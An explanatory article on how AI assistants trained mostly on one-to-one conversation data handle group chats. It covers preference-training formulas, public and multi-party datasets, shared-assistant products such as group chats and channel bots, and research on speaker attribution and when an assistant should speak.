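# Assistants Trained on One-to-One Data and Used in Group Conversations

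## What is the gap between how assistants are trained and where they are used?

An AI assistant is a large language model that developers train in two phases, first to predict text of every kind and then to answer requests in conversation. In nearly all the examples for the second phase, a person writes, the assistant replies, and the same person writes again. Researchers call this one-to-one, or dyadic, data. Companies now also place assistants in team channels, group chats and video calls. A conversation with at least three participants, one of whom may be the assistant, is a multi-party conversation. Some or all of the people in it are principals, meaning participants whose goals or instructions the assistant should act on. The term comes from economics, where a principal is someone on whose behalf an agent acts.

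Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy work at a small software company and share an assistant in a team channel, where all three can post and read its replies. A release has slipped by two weeks, and the company needs to send customers one note about it. Ana manages the project and wants half a page today. Ben wrote the code that failed and wants the note to fully explain the cause, because the customers' engineers will ask. Cy looks after the customer accounts and wants nothing sent until someone has phoned the largest customer. The assistant drafts half a page. Ana gives it a thumbs-up. Ben replies that it leaves out the cause. Cy writes "hold on", which could be an instruction to the assistant or a remark to Ana.

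Group conversations are ordinary for people, but they are an unusual input for the assistant because of how developers turn conversations into training data.

### From a conversation to a training signal

A language model reads a conversation as one long string of text. The chat template is the fixed format for that string. It marks where each message begins and ends and gives each message a role. The usual roles are system (the standing instructions from whoever runs the service), user and assistant. Some makers have added a developer role, but Yang, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that this still does not distinguish one end user from another. Early templates for the open Llama 2 and Mistral chat models also produced an error unless user and assistant messages alternated. If Ana, Ben and Cy post three messages in a row, the surrounding software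 has to join them into one before such a model can read them.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect instruction data, which pairs requests with good replies, and adjust the model so that those replies become more probable. For a conversation so far $x$ and a reply $y$ made of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, they minimize

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

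where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token. The sum usually runs over the assistant's tokens only, and the user's words serve as context. The shape of the data matters here. Nearly every user message in it has a reply after it, so the model gets almost no examples in which silence was the right choice. Every request in $x$ also comes from the one person the reply is for. A model that reads everything under the user role as the wishes of a single person therefore loses nothing in training.

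Preference data comes next: records of which of two or more replies a person judged better. OpenAI described the recipe in its InstructGPT paper of 2022, in which about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine replies to a prompt. The developers then train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score $r(x, y)$. To connect scores with choices they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

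$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the half-page note scores 2 and the full explanation scores 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that a rater picks the note is about 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent. Training the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

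Reinforcement learning then pushes the assistant toward replies with high scores:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term, scaled by a constant $\beta$, penalizes the model for drifting too far from its state after fine-tuning. Direct preference optimization, a popular method from 2023, skips the separate reward model but uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

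The score $r$ depends on the conversation and the reply, but not on who is judging. If Ana prefers the half page and Ben the full explanation, the two records contradict each other, and the formula can only treat the contradiction as noise around one common scale. This omission matters little in a private chat, because the person who asks also reads the answer, and the rater either is that person or stands in for them. In the channel, someone other than the asker can read and judge a reply, as when Ben judges one that the assistant wrote at Ana's request.

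The formula does not rule groups out, though. The context $x$ can hold any text, including a transcript in which three named people disagree, and a reward model could learn from such transcripts that a draft which ignores Cy deserves a low score. What the formula lacks is a place for the fact that a given judgment is Ben's. Supplying it would mean a separate score $r_i(x, y)$ for each person $i$, and then someone has to decide how three scores become one action. Yang and colleagues write the group problem as

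$$\max_{a}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, U_i(a),$$

subject to rules about authority and about who may see what. Here $a$ is an action such as posting a draft, $U_i(a)$ is its value to participant $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight, the number that fixes how much participant $i$ counts. Their formulation takes the weights as given from outside. Ordinary preference training contains no weights for named people at all, so whoever contributes more labels counts for more.

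Developers first train language models on general text, which includes plenty of group conversation in forum threads, play scripts and chat logs. The assumption of a single user enters in the second phase, when developers turn the general text predictor into an assistant. A model may therefore be able to follow a three-way argument without having learned how to serve the three people in it. Yang and colleagues' tests of 26 models are consistent with this. The best models handled several users to some degree without special preparation, but did markedly worse when the users' instructions conflicted.

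### What the public datasets record

The large AI companies keep most of their training data secret, but five public datasets give a good idea of its usual format. The datasets differ in how much information they preserve about the people who wrote the text.

| Dataset | Contents | What marks the speaker | What marks the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic, 2022) | About 170,000 pairs of dialogues, one preferred and one rejected | The labels "Human" and "Assistant" | Nothing |
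| OpenAssistant Conversations (2023) | About 161,000 messages in branching threads, by more than 13,500 volunteers | The roles "prompter" and "assistant", plus an anonymous ID for each message's author | Nothing; the published ranks merge several volunteers' rankings |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (2023) | One million chats with 25 models | The roles "user" and "assistant" | No judgments |
| WildChat (2024) | About one million chats with ChatGPT | The roles "user" and "assistant", plus a scrambled internet address and a rough location | No judgments |
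| PRISM (2024) | About 8,000 conversations with 21 models, from a pool of 1,500 people in 75 countries | One participant per conversation, with an ID that leads to a survey profile | The same participant, under the same ID |

OpenAssistant comes closest to group conversation because different volunteers could write successive turns of the same thread, some as prompter and some as assistant, which the author IDs make visible. But each volunteer wrote as though there were a single user, and nobody in the thread spoke to anybody else. In WildChat, by contrast, several people can look like one user because a family or an office may share an internet address.

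PRISM is the most informative of the five about whose preferences a model learns. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, who built it, linked each rating to the person who gave it and to what that person had told them about their background and values, so a researcher can fit a separate $r_i$ for individuals or for kinds of people. But each participant talked to the models alone.

Disagreement among raters who each judge a private chat is different from disagreement among several people in one chat. The first kind is familiar. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and there is a large literature on how to combine such labels. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cy each open a private chat and ask for a note to customers. They will rate the results differently, but a service that knows their preferences can give Ana half a page and Ben two pages, so nobody has to compromise.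 In a shared channel, the assistant writes one draft for all three. A dataset of private chats, however large and however diverse its raters, contains no case in which making a reply better for one participant made it worse for another.

The channel also changes the feedback itself. Ben sees Ana's thumbs-up before he responds, which may lead him to soften or sharpen his objection. Cy's "hold on" is feedback only if Cy meant it for the assistant. Private ratings avoid both problems because one person fills out each form and it is clear what they are rating.

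Even research on assistants that interact with several people does not always treat each person as a principal. Yang and colleagues observe that recent systems of this kind mostly use the additional people as sources of information. In such a system, the assistant might ask Ben what caused the fault so that it can finish Ana's note, but it would not take into account his wish for a longer note.

### Three ways to write several people into a template

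When the assistant in the channel has to read what Ana, Ben and Cy wrote, the software can present the messages in three ways.

It can place all of them under the single user role without names. The model then receives requests for half a page today and a full account of the cause, followed by a request to send nothing yet. This reads like one person who cannot decide, and a natural response is to follow the latest instruction, here Cy's.

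The software can keep the single user role and write each speaker's name into the text. Yang and colleagues did this in their tests because none of the interfaces they tried offered distinct roles for several end users. They used three notations: the name followed by "says", the name followed by a colon, and XML tags around each message. The names make speaker attribution possible, which means matching each message and the wishes in it to the right participant, but the model has to do this by reading the text. The labels are also ordinary text, so if Cy types "Ana:" at the start of a line, the model may receive the same input as if Ana had written it, unless the software checks for this. OpenAI's Chat Completions interface has a tidier option, a name field beside the role, but the role is still "user" for everyone.

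Or the template can have a separate role for each user, which Yang and colleagues call the native form. The software would set the role from the login, so nobody could fake it by typing, and developers could attach permissions or a rank to it. But a model has to learn what a new role marker means, and that requires training on conversations in which several users have their own roles. A channel can also grow from three people on Monday to nineteen on Friday, so a practical design would need roles that work for any number of people, including people the model has not encountered. For now the middle format is the workable one, and it relies mostly on the model to read the conversation correctly.

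### Where people share assistants

On November 13, 2025, OpenAI began a pilot of group chats in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and a week later it began extending them to logged-in users worldwide. According to *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), a user could invite up to twenty people through a link, and one ChatGPT would take part in their conversation. OpenAI wrote that it had taught the model new social behaviors for groups, including deciding from the flow of the conversation when to reply and when to stay quiet, but it did not describe the training data or method. At least one large developer has therefore trained for groups in some form, so the claim that assistants learn only from one-to-one data is safe for public datasets but less certain for private ones.

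The one-user assumption extended to ChatGPT's usage limits. Each reply counted against the limit of the person ChatGPT was responding to, and that person's subscription determined which models were available. The system therefore had to assign each reply to one user, even when the reply served the whole group.

OpenAI soon ended the experiment, announcing in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that nobody could create or join a group chat after July 9, 2026, and that existing chats would become read-only later. The company said it was doing this to simplify the product. It did not cite poor behavior by the assistant, so the closure is weak evidence about how well the assistant worked in group chats.

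Workplace products were arriving in the meantime. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) had announced agents that a team builds once and uses together in ChatGPT or the messaging service Slack. Anthropic followed on June 23 with Claude Tag, the nearest match to the channel that Ana, Ben and Cy use. *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) describes a single Claude per Slack channel that deals with everyone there. Anyone in the channel can see its work and take over a task where a colleague left off. Anthropic reported that an internal version already produced 65 percent of its product team's code.

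In a Slack channel with Claude Tag, anyone can redirect a running task by replying in its thread, even if they didn't start it, and they don't need to mention Claude again, according to Anthropic's *How it works*. Tools, permissions and memory normally belong to the channel, so a manager and a newcomer can do the same things through the assistant, and anyone in the channel can correct or delete what it remembers. By default, every member of the connected Slack workspace can use it in a channel, although the organization's owner can limit this to certain people or roles, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag*. A direct message to Claude is a one-to-one conversation and uses the sender's own accounts.

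Claude Tag also has to record whose request it is carrying out. When someone in a thread has Claude post in another channel, a line under the post names the person who last addressed Claude in that thread. If Ana asked for the customer note and Ben was the last to give an instruction, the line would name only Ben. Administrators can see a fuller log that includes who requested each task.

Other companies released similar products within weeks. Slack Code appeared on August 20, 2026. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) reported that it opens a dedicated channel for each project, where coding agents such as Claude Code, Devin and GitHub Copilot work in view of the team. In one demonstration, a designer dropped a design file into the channel in the middle of a task, and the agent started using it. SpaceXSI, which makes the Grok models, launched shared assistants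 called Team Bots on September 28. *Team Bots* (SpaceXSI, 2026) describes how each person's own chats with the bot stay private, with separate memories for each user, while everyone in a Slack channel can question the same bot and read its answers. By November 2, the company had added Microsoft Teams and video calls. *Introducing Grok Bot 1.0* (SpaceXSI, 2026) advertised that the bots learn the team's preferences from everyone they work with, but it is hard to say what the team prefers if Ana likes short notes and Ben likes long ones.

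ChatGPT Space, launched on September 29, is mostly a shared workspace rather than a shared assistant. Several people edit the same pages, but each works with their own ChatGPT (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT's new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*), so the conversations stay one-to-one. OpenAI extended Space to its cheaper Plus subscription in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users*). On the day it launched Space, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT was coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams (Holt, 2026, *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects*), which bears more directly on group use. There, colleagues without their own ChatGPT license can add context and refine the result in the same conversation, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 推出 ChatGPT 资料空间等 AI 协同工具*.

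| Product | Start | Who can see the assistant's work | Who can steer it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT group chats | November 13, 2025 (winding down from July 9, 2026) | Everyone in the chat | Anyone in the chat | OpenAI |
| Claude Tag, in a channel | June 23, 2026 | Everyone in the channel | Anyone in the channel, including in a thread that a colleague began | Anthropic |
| Slack Code | August 20, 2026 | The team in the project's channel | Anyone in that channel | Nuñez |
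| Grok Team Bots | September 28, 2026 | One person in a private chat; everyone in a Slack channel | One person in a private chat; everyone in a Slack channel | SpaceXSI |
| ChatGPT Space | September 29, 2026 | Collaborators see the shared page | Each person steers their own ChatGPT; comments on the page can also hand it work | Keverenge |

By default, the channel products let anyone present give the assistant instructions, and a later instruction can redirect an earlier one. In Claude Tag, any member of a channel can also turn off the assistant's automatic replies, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), so Cy could turn them off for Ana and Ben too. Equal control is simple and may be enough for three colleagues who trust one another, but it leaves their disagreements to be settled by the order in which they type, or by the model.

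### What researchers have found when other people enter

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of the consequences so far. It is a scoping review, which maps a field without trying to measure an effect. The reviewers searched five databases for work from January 2022 to September 2026 and found 4,086 records, or 3,470 without duplicates. They screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining 237 records in full, and kept 48. They then found ten more through Google Scholar and reference lists. Of the 58 works included, 38 date from 2026.

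The reviewers excluded 118 of the 237 papers because they did not concern a language-model assistant built around a single user, six because they involved no one beyond that user, and 65 because they did not trace a risk to the involvement of several people. Because of the last criterion, every study left in the collection reports a problem. The review can therefore show what kinds of things go wrong, but not how often they go wrong or whether the one-user design is to blame, since an assistant built for groups from the start might make some of the same mistakes.

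Chen and colleagues counted 118 separate risk instances in the 58 studies. Each is a traceable case in which another person became involved and something went wrong or plausibly could. The studies had their own evidence for 94 of these, such as experiments or interviews, and relied on argument for the other 24. Workplaces were the most common setting, with 31 instances. Of the 123 roles the reviewers coded, 100 belonged to people who dealt with the assistant directly or through its messages and actions, and 23 to people it only overheard or read about.

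The reviewers sorted the problems into five groups, and four of them could easily occur in the channel with the customer note. The assistant may attribute Ben's request to Ana, or answer a remark Cy meant for Ana. It may repeat in the channel something Ana told it in confidence. It may finish the note before everyone has said what they need. It may let an instruction from someone with less authority override one from someone with more. The fifth group is about how sharing an assistant affects its users. In studies of shared accounts, users edited their prompts, deleted histories or moved to private accounts because others could see their conversations.

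Most of the problems documented in this literature have no tested remedy. Of the 118 instances, the source study had built or tested a response for 32, only proposed one for 70, and offered none for 16. These figures probably understate the available remedies, because the reviewers excluded papers that presented a mechanism for groups without also documenting a full risk. The tested responses mostly involve recognizing speakers, managing turns, and controlling information and permissions. Much less work addresses how to reconcile what different people want. Chen and colleagues found no demonstrated mechanism that reliably turns several participants' preferences into a final plan that is both feasible and fair to them.

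## Which multi-party conversation datasets exist, and what do they lack?

A complete preference record for the channel that Ana, Ben and Cy share would contain the conversation so far, two drafts of the customer note, and each person's separate verdict on them. One-to-one datasets contain similar records, but with a single judge. In HH-RLHF and on the voting website Arena, that judge is the person who was chatting, according to *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026).

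Most known datasets of group conversations don't include an assistant. The few that contain one don't include comparisons between two replies, and they usually don't show what each person thought of the reply the group got.

### Recordings and logs of people

Researchers collected group conversations long before chat assistants existed, mainly to study turn-taking and to build tools such as meeting summarizers. Mahajan and Shaikh (2021), in *On the Need for Thoughtful Data Collection for Multi-Party Dialogue*, drew on 343 papers to catalog the English-language datasets.

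Two corpora of recorded meetings, AMI and ICSI, come closest to office conversation. AMI has about 100 hours from 175 meetings, usually with four people, and ICSI has 72 hours from 75 meetings with three to ten people. The ICSI recordings come from research groups that would have met anyway. In most AMI meetings, the participants played roles in an invented company designing a remote control, so their real jobs didn't depend on the outcome.

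Transcripts of speech leave out a good deal, including when people talk over one another and when they address someone just by looking at them. *Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) used AMI's labels for whom a speaker was addressing. *Don't Stop the Multi-Party! On Generating Synthetic Written Multi-Party Conversations with Constraints* (Penzo, Guerini and colleagues, 2026) rejected both meeting corpora because they lacked this information, so the labels are probably incomplete.

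Written conversation is easier to collect in bulk. Volunteers answer questions about the Ubuntu operating system in public IRC chat rooms, and researchers have turned the logs into several datasets. The best known has 930,000 dialogues, but its makers split the group chat into exchanges between two people. Another version keeps the groups. Penzo and colleagues searched its 700,000 conversations for those with 15 messages, four to six speakers and replies that link everyone together, and found 13,714. Wei, Shuster and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Party Chat*, mention two further weaknesses of logs like these: several helpers often give the same answer, and it can be unclear who is talking to whom.

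Software researchers have built similar collections from the kinds of chat tools offices use. A 2020 dataset by Preetha Chatterjee and colleagues has about 39,000 conversations from public Slack communities for programmers. DISCO, from 2022, has about 1.5 million messages from four programming communities on Discord, and GitterCom, from 2020, has 10,000 labeled messages from Gitter, a chat service for developers. The people in these datasets use much the same software as Ana, Ben and Cy, but few of them share an employer, a customer or a deadline.

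The Reddit corpus in Mahajan and Shaikh's survey has about 85,000 conversations among 521,000 people. Reddit discussions form trees. A post or comment can have several replies, but the site links each comment to exactly one earlier comment or post. If Ben answers Ana and Cy in one comment, the data links his comment to only one of them.

Bhagtani and colleagues also use two corpora in which the talk follows a script or a fixed procedure. The first contains transcripts of the television series *Friends*, with three to six speakers in a typical scene. Screenwriters wrote this dialogue to entertain, and Mahajan and Shaikh note that scripts lack the hesitations and repetitions of ordinary speech. The second, SPGISpeech 2.0, contains earnings calls, in which a company's executives present its results and take questions from financial analysts. The next speaker is much easier to predict on such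 a call than in a team channel.

None of the speakers in these corpora was trying to be an assistant. A manager interrupts a meeting because she has the authority to do so, and a model that imitated her would be interrupting without that authority. The transcripts also include only what someone said, not what they could have said instead, so there are no pairs of replies to compare. Reactions are hard to use too. If Ben says "good idea" to Ana, he may like the idea, or he may be deferring to her because she runs the project. These corpora are better suited to the first phase of training, on general text.

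### Groups with an artificial participant

In 2021, Mahajan and Shaikh knew of hardly any corpora in which a machine took part in a group conversation. They describe the 2004 Mission Rehearsal Exercise corpus, which has about 2,000 utterances from sessions in which trainees playing a lieutenant talked with virtual characters. They also describe a corpus of three-way negotiations that grew out of it.

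MultiLIGHT, which Wei and colleagues released in 2023, is often described as the first large dataset for chatbots in group conversations. It has 10,917 conversations and 313,433 messages, all written by more than 300 crowdworkers in three-person chat rooms. Each worker played a character, such as a tavern owner or a talking mouse, in one of 579 fantasy locations. They could write whenever they liked, and the software logged when each message arrived.

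After collecting the data, Wei and colleagues tested what models had learned from it. One crowdworker at a time chatted with two characters controlled by models, tagged each of their messages for faults, and then rated the whole chat. A model trained partly on MultiLIGHT mistook its own or another character's identity in 2.2 percent of its messages, compared with 25.5 percent for the best earlier model. Its average rating was 3.8 out of 5, and the earlier model's was 2.5.

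Those two models differ in more than their training data, but a more controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues trained the same base model with and without MultiLIGHT and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. Adding MultiLIGHT lowered perplexity from 17.4 to 13.3 on group chats and barely changed it on two-party chats. Group data can therefore teach a model something that one-to-one data does not.

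The ratings are less useful for the problem in the team channel, because each came from the only human in the chat and no other person could disagree. The raters also didn't seem to mind who spoke when, since they rated a model trained to choose the next speaker about the same as a random choice. Wei and colleagues suspect that the order of turns matters little in an open-ended fantasy chat. It matters more in the team channel, where the company could lose a customer if someone sends the note before Cy's phone call.

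Large logs of real assistants in groups are more recent. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects 182,707 public threads from the social network X that include Grok, the assistant built into the site. The threads contain about 1.1 million posts by 241,386 users, from March to early October 2025. Many are group conversations only in a weak sense, since the most common length is three posts and people in most threads interact little with one another. In a smaller set of threads, mostly with fewer than 20 people, the participants interact closely.

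@GrokSet records how many likes, reposts and replies each post received, which is a kind of feedback. Within the same thread, Grok's posts drew about 8 percent fewer likes and 38 percent fewer replies than people's. Migliarini and colleagues suggest that Grok's neutral tone and lack of a social identity discourage people from liking or replying. But fewer replies could also mean that Grok had answered the question. The totals also don't show who clicked, and many of those people may never have written in the thread. Users often asked Grok to settle political arguments, so a like may just mean that the answer favored the reader's side.

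*One Assistant, Many Memories* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents GroupAssistBench, which is closer to how a shared assistant is used in practice. It is built from 50 Chinese-language group chats in which people used an assistant in a commercial app while planning trips, taking classes, pursuing hobbies or coordinating projects. The 80,299 messages include the assistant's original replies. The benchmark uses 2,395 questions and requests to test whether a model, given the chat up to some point, can recall what members said and use it to help them.

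To decide which mistakes to penalize, Hu and colleagues looked at how members had reacted to the assistant. In five of the groups, a keyword search found 423 messages that came right after an assistant reply and seemed negative. A language model then discarded those that were not corrections, or that disputed general knowledge instead of something about the members, which left 97. One member had told the assistant, "not three, I did four sheets." The most common complaints were that the assistant had distorted a fact (24) or misread what a member was currently doing (23).

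These corrections are valuable because each is tied to a particular reply and to a member identified by a pseudonym. Unlike ratings, they record only displeasure, and only from people who bothered to object. When one member corrected the assistant and the other eight kept quiet, the data doesn't show whether the eight agreed, had no opinion or had not read the message.

GroupAssistBench also leaves out situations like Ana, Ben and Cy's, where an assistant has to act while people still want different things. Its questions about conflicting information need one current answer, so Hu and colleagues included a disagreement between members only if the conversation later resolved it. That restriction is sensible for a memory test.

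### Old conversations with new labels

Another approach is to take a conversation among people and work out what an assistant could have done in it. Bhagtani and colleagues' benchmark does this with AMI, *Friends* and SPGISpeech. It treats each listener in turn as the assistant and labels whether that person spoke next.

*GroupGPT* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to private chats. It describes a group chatbot in which a small model decides when to speak and a large one writes the reply. To train the small model, the researchers made a dataset called MUIR. Thirty volunteers exported nearly 50 English-language group chats from their own apps, after everyone in each group had agreed. OpenAI's GPT-4o then marked where an assistant should have joined in and why. It chose among five kinds of contribution: comforting someone, making a suggestion, correcting a fact, adding background,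 or smoothing over the tone. The researchers divided the annotated chats into 2,500 segments, each labeled with one of these kinds or "stay silent".

The chats in MUIR are real, but the labels depend on how the dataset was built. Each segment has 20 messages and counts as a moment to speak if GPT-4o placed a contribution anywhere in the last five, so the label only roughly indicates when to speak. This rule also let the researchers control how often silence was the correct answer. Three people corrected the 500 test segments, and the instructions favored speaking too often over missing a chance to help.

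When Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between speaking and staying silent in the test segments, it agreed with the final labels 58 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for random guessing and 86 percent for human evaluators. The researchers think large models are too cautious for the task. However, the models are too cautious only by the standard the researchers set, and the members of the 50 groups never said how often they would want an assistant to join in.

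No relabeled dataset shows how people would have reacted to the assistant, because nobody in the original conversation saw its contribution. If it had spoken, someone might have thanked it or told it to be quiet, and the next messages would have been different.

### Why workplace chats stay private

A person who talks to a chatbot alone can share that conversation without asking anyone else. WildChat collected such conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they typed. A group chat contains other people's words, so researchers need everyone's permission, which Shen and colleagues obtained for MUIR. If one person refuses, researchers have to drop the whole chat or cut that person's messages, which makes the others seem to be answering no one. In workplace chats, the employer also has a say, and the messages may contain prices, customers' names and unannounced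 plans.

Mahajan and Shaikh point out that hiding a speaker's identity also requires changing the places where other people refer to that speaker. Replacing names with labels isn't enough, because if "Ask Cy, she handles our largest customer" becomes "Ask User C, she handles our largest customer," any colleague can still identify Cy.

Releasing a dataset like GroupAssistBench takes a lot of work. The data provider's privacy reviewers approved the use of the chats for research, and the researchers received them only after names had been replaced with pseudonyms and the text rewritten to remove personal details. A safety filter had also blanked out 2.5 percent of the messages. The provider keeps the originals. Hu and colleagues promise to publish the rewritten version once their paper has been accepted and the data has been reviewed again. The rewriting is meant to preserve the facts and who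 stated them, but it may not preserve tone, which researchers would need to judge whether a curt "fine" meant yes.

Company archives are rarely public because firms have no reason to release them. The main exception is the Enron email collection, which a US regulator published while investigating the company. Most of the conversations researchers can freely use were meant for an audience, such as forum posts, television scripts and calls with investors.

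### Conversations written by language models

Synthetic data avoids much of the consent problem, but Penzo and colleagues warn that models trained on social media may reproduce personal details from it. Their study is also a good guide to how researchers make and check synthetic conversations.

Four small open models wrote conversations based on a controversial statement and a list of constraints. Each conversation needed four to six speakers and 15 messages of at most 50 words each. The instructions fixed how many speakers were for and against the statement. Every speaker had to say something, the first message had to address the whole group, and speakers could not address themselves. For every message, the model had to name the speaker and the addressees.

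Penzo and colleagues had the models generate conversations in two ways. In one, a model wrote the whole conversation in a single pass. In the other, it first created the speakers and then wrote one turn at a time, choosing who would speak to whom before writing each message. Each model generated 102,600 conversations with each method, and a program then checked them against the constraints, with some leeway on length.

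Many of the generated conversations did not meet all the constraints. Writing turn by turn, Qwen2.5 met them all in 78 percent of its conversations and Llama 3.1 in 67 percent. In a single pass, those rates were only 20 and 15 percent, most often because the number of speakers or the split of opinions was wrong. Of the other two models, OLMo 2 reached 19 percent turn by turn and almost zero in a single pass, and Ministral stayed below 5 percent with both methods. The turn-by-turn method took four to eight times as long but produced less repetitive text, especially with Llama 3.1.

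Two trained annotators read 96 of the conversations by Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 that had passed and scored them from 1 to 5. They found the conversations natural on the whole, with averages between 4.0 and 4.5. Scores were lowest for whether a message named the right addressees and no one else, with every combination of model and method averaging below 4. This is a serious flaw in data for group assistants, because the addressee labels are a large part of the data's value. It's also hard to catch automatically. When Penzo and colleagues tried OpenAI's o3-mini as a substitute for the annotators, its scores correlated positively with theirs on everything except addressees.

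The synthetic groups were more tightly connected than the 13,714 Ubuntu conversations on all five measures that Penzo and colleagues used. Speakers interacted with more of the other members, answered one another more often, and more often formed triangles in which all three people interacted. Penzo and colleagues see this as a strength, since logs from online platforms leave out many of the people a message is meant for. But the comparison is between synthetic political debates and technical support chats, so it doesn't show whether real debates of the same size are as dense. The synthetic groups also leave out members who read everything and say nothing, as some do in real groups, because the constraints require everyone to speak.

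In *LLMBERJACK* (Bottona, Penzo and colleagues, 2026), an annotator turns an online debate into a conversation that reads like a single group chat. The tool displays the debate as a tree of replies, and the annotator picks messages from its branches, puts them in order, and decides whom each one addresses. A language model can help by describing each speaker's style and rewriting messages to fit, and the annotator accepts, edits or rejects its suggestions.

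The tool is meant for debates from sites such as Reddit, but Bottona and colleagues tested it on four trees written by GPT-4.1. In each tree, four speakers replied to every message, including their own, for three rounds. Each tree therefore has $1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85$ messages and is far more regular than any real discussion. Four annotators turned each tree into conversations of 10 to 15 messages, half of them with the tree on screen and half with a flat list. Two evaluators then compared the results and found the conversations made with the tree view more natural in 66 percent of comparisons and less natural in 28 percent.

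They also preferred the versions edited with a language model, by 64 percent to 17 percent for general quality. Editing was 83 percent faster with the model, but annotators always edited a conversation by hand first and used the model on the next one, so some of the gain may come from practice. The participants reported that the model sometimes added the same interjections repeatedly, which they had to correct. The study used so few trees and people that these figures are only a first indication, and Bottona and colleagues report no significance tests.

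Flattening a reply tree into a single chat also changes what messages mean. A reply to one message may follow a different one, and the annotator, rather than the writer, decides whom it addresses. This may not matter for studying how conversations are structured, but it would matter for preference data, because a "no, that's wrong" attached to the wrong message becomes a false judgment of that message.

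Several datasets for assistants rely on generated conversations. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) and the earlier DiscussLLM train models to time their contributions, and GroupMemBench tests their memory of what members said. A generator can easily produce a disagreement among three people and each person's reaction to the assistant's draft, but those reactions would reflect the generator's assumptions about what a project manager or an engineer wants. If it always writes characters who like a polite compromise, a model trained on its output will learn that compromises please everyone.

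### Which datasets have ratings of the assistant

The published descriptions often state no formal license, so the table's last column gives whatever is known about access. A dash means the description gives no figure or terms.

| Dataset | Size | Speakers | Setting | Labels | Assistant present | Ratings of its turns | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | 175 meetings, 100 hours | 4–5 | Mostly staged design meetings | Transcripts; some addressees | No | None | Creative Commons, with credit |
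| ICSI | 75 meetings, 72 hours | 3–10 | Research meetings | Transcripts; type of utterance | No | None | Public |
| Ubuntu IRC, group version | 700,000 conversations | Varies | Technical help | Speaker; explicit addressee | No | None | Public |
| Slack, Discord and Gitter collections | 39,000 conversations (Slack); 1.5 million messages (Discord); 10,000 messages (Gitter) | Varies | Programming communities | Separate conversations (Slack, Discord); purpose of message (Gitter) | No | None | Public |
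| Reddit corpus | 85,000 conversations | 521,000 in total | Forum | Reply links | No | None | Public |
| *Friends* | 8,970 decision points in *Speak or Stay Silent* | 3–6 | Television comedy | Speaker | No | None | Public transcripts of copyrighted scripts |
| SPGISpeech 2.0 | 99,290 decision points in *Speak or Stay Silent* | Several | Earnings calls | Transcripts | No | None | Public |
| MultiLIGHT | 10,917 conversations | 3 | Fantasy role play | Speaker, character, time | Only in later tests | One person per test chat | Public |
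| @GrokSet | 182,707 threads | 241,386 in total | Public posts on X | Reply structure, topic, tone | Yes | Totals of likes and replies | Post IDs only; text must come from X |
| GroupAssistBench | 50 groups, 80,299 messages | Varies | Everyday group chats in Chinese | Facts needed for each answer | Yes | None; 97 corrections by members | Promised |
| MUIR | 2,500 segments from nearly 50 groups | Varies | Private group chats | When and why to speak | Imagined afterwards | None | Public |
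| *Speak or Stay Silent* | 120,160 decision points | Varies | AMI, *Friends*, SPGISpeech | Speak or stay silent | A human stands in | None | Public |
| When2Speak | 216,799 examples from 16,000 conversations | 2–6, plus the assistant | Synthetic discussions | Speak or stay silent | Generated | None | Public |
| DiscussLLM | – | – | Synthetic discussions | When and how to speak | Generated | None | Not released |
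| GroupMemBench | 715 questions | – | Synthetic group chats | Correct answers | Answers questions about the chat | None | – |
| Penzo and colleagues | About 80,000 valid conversations from the best setup | 4–6 | Synthetic debates | Speaker, addressees, opinion | No | None | Public |
| LLMberjack test | 48 conversations | 4 | Debates cut from synthetic trees | Speaker, addressees | No | None | Tool is public |

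According to their published descriptions, none of these datasets includes separate ratings of the same assistant turn by several participants. The search for such ratings was not exhaustive, so another dataset may have them.

The user studies behind the datasets come closer than the datasets to recording how several people judge an assistant they share. Shen and colleagues tested GroupGPT in live discussions among groups of five and six people and asked the participants to score its timing, brevity and usefulness. But the participants scored its behavior over the whole discussion, and the published results are averages. An average of 4.4 for timing can't show whether one member found a particular interruption helpful while another found it rude.

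Asking everyone about a single reply would not require new technology. A channel could show Ana, Ben and Cy two drafts of the customer note and let each choose privately before seeing the others' choices. Researchers already collect each group member's opinion on statements written for the whole group, though usually outside an ongoing conversation with an assistant.

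## Can an assistant learn when to speak in a group and when to stay silent?

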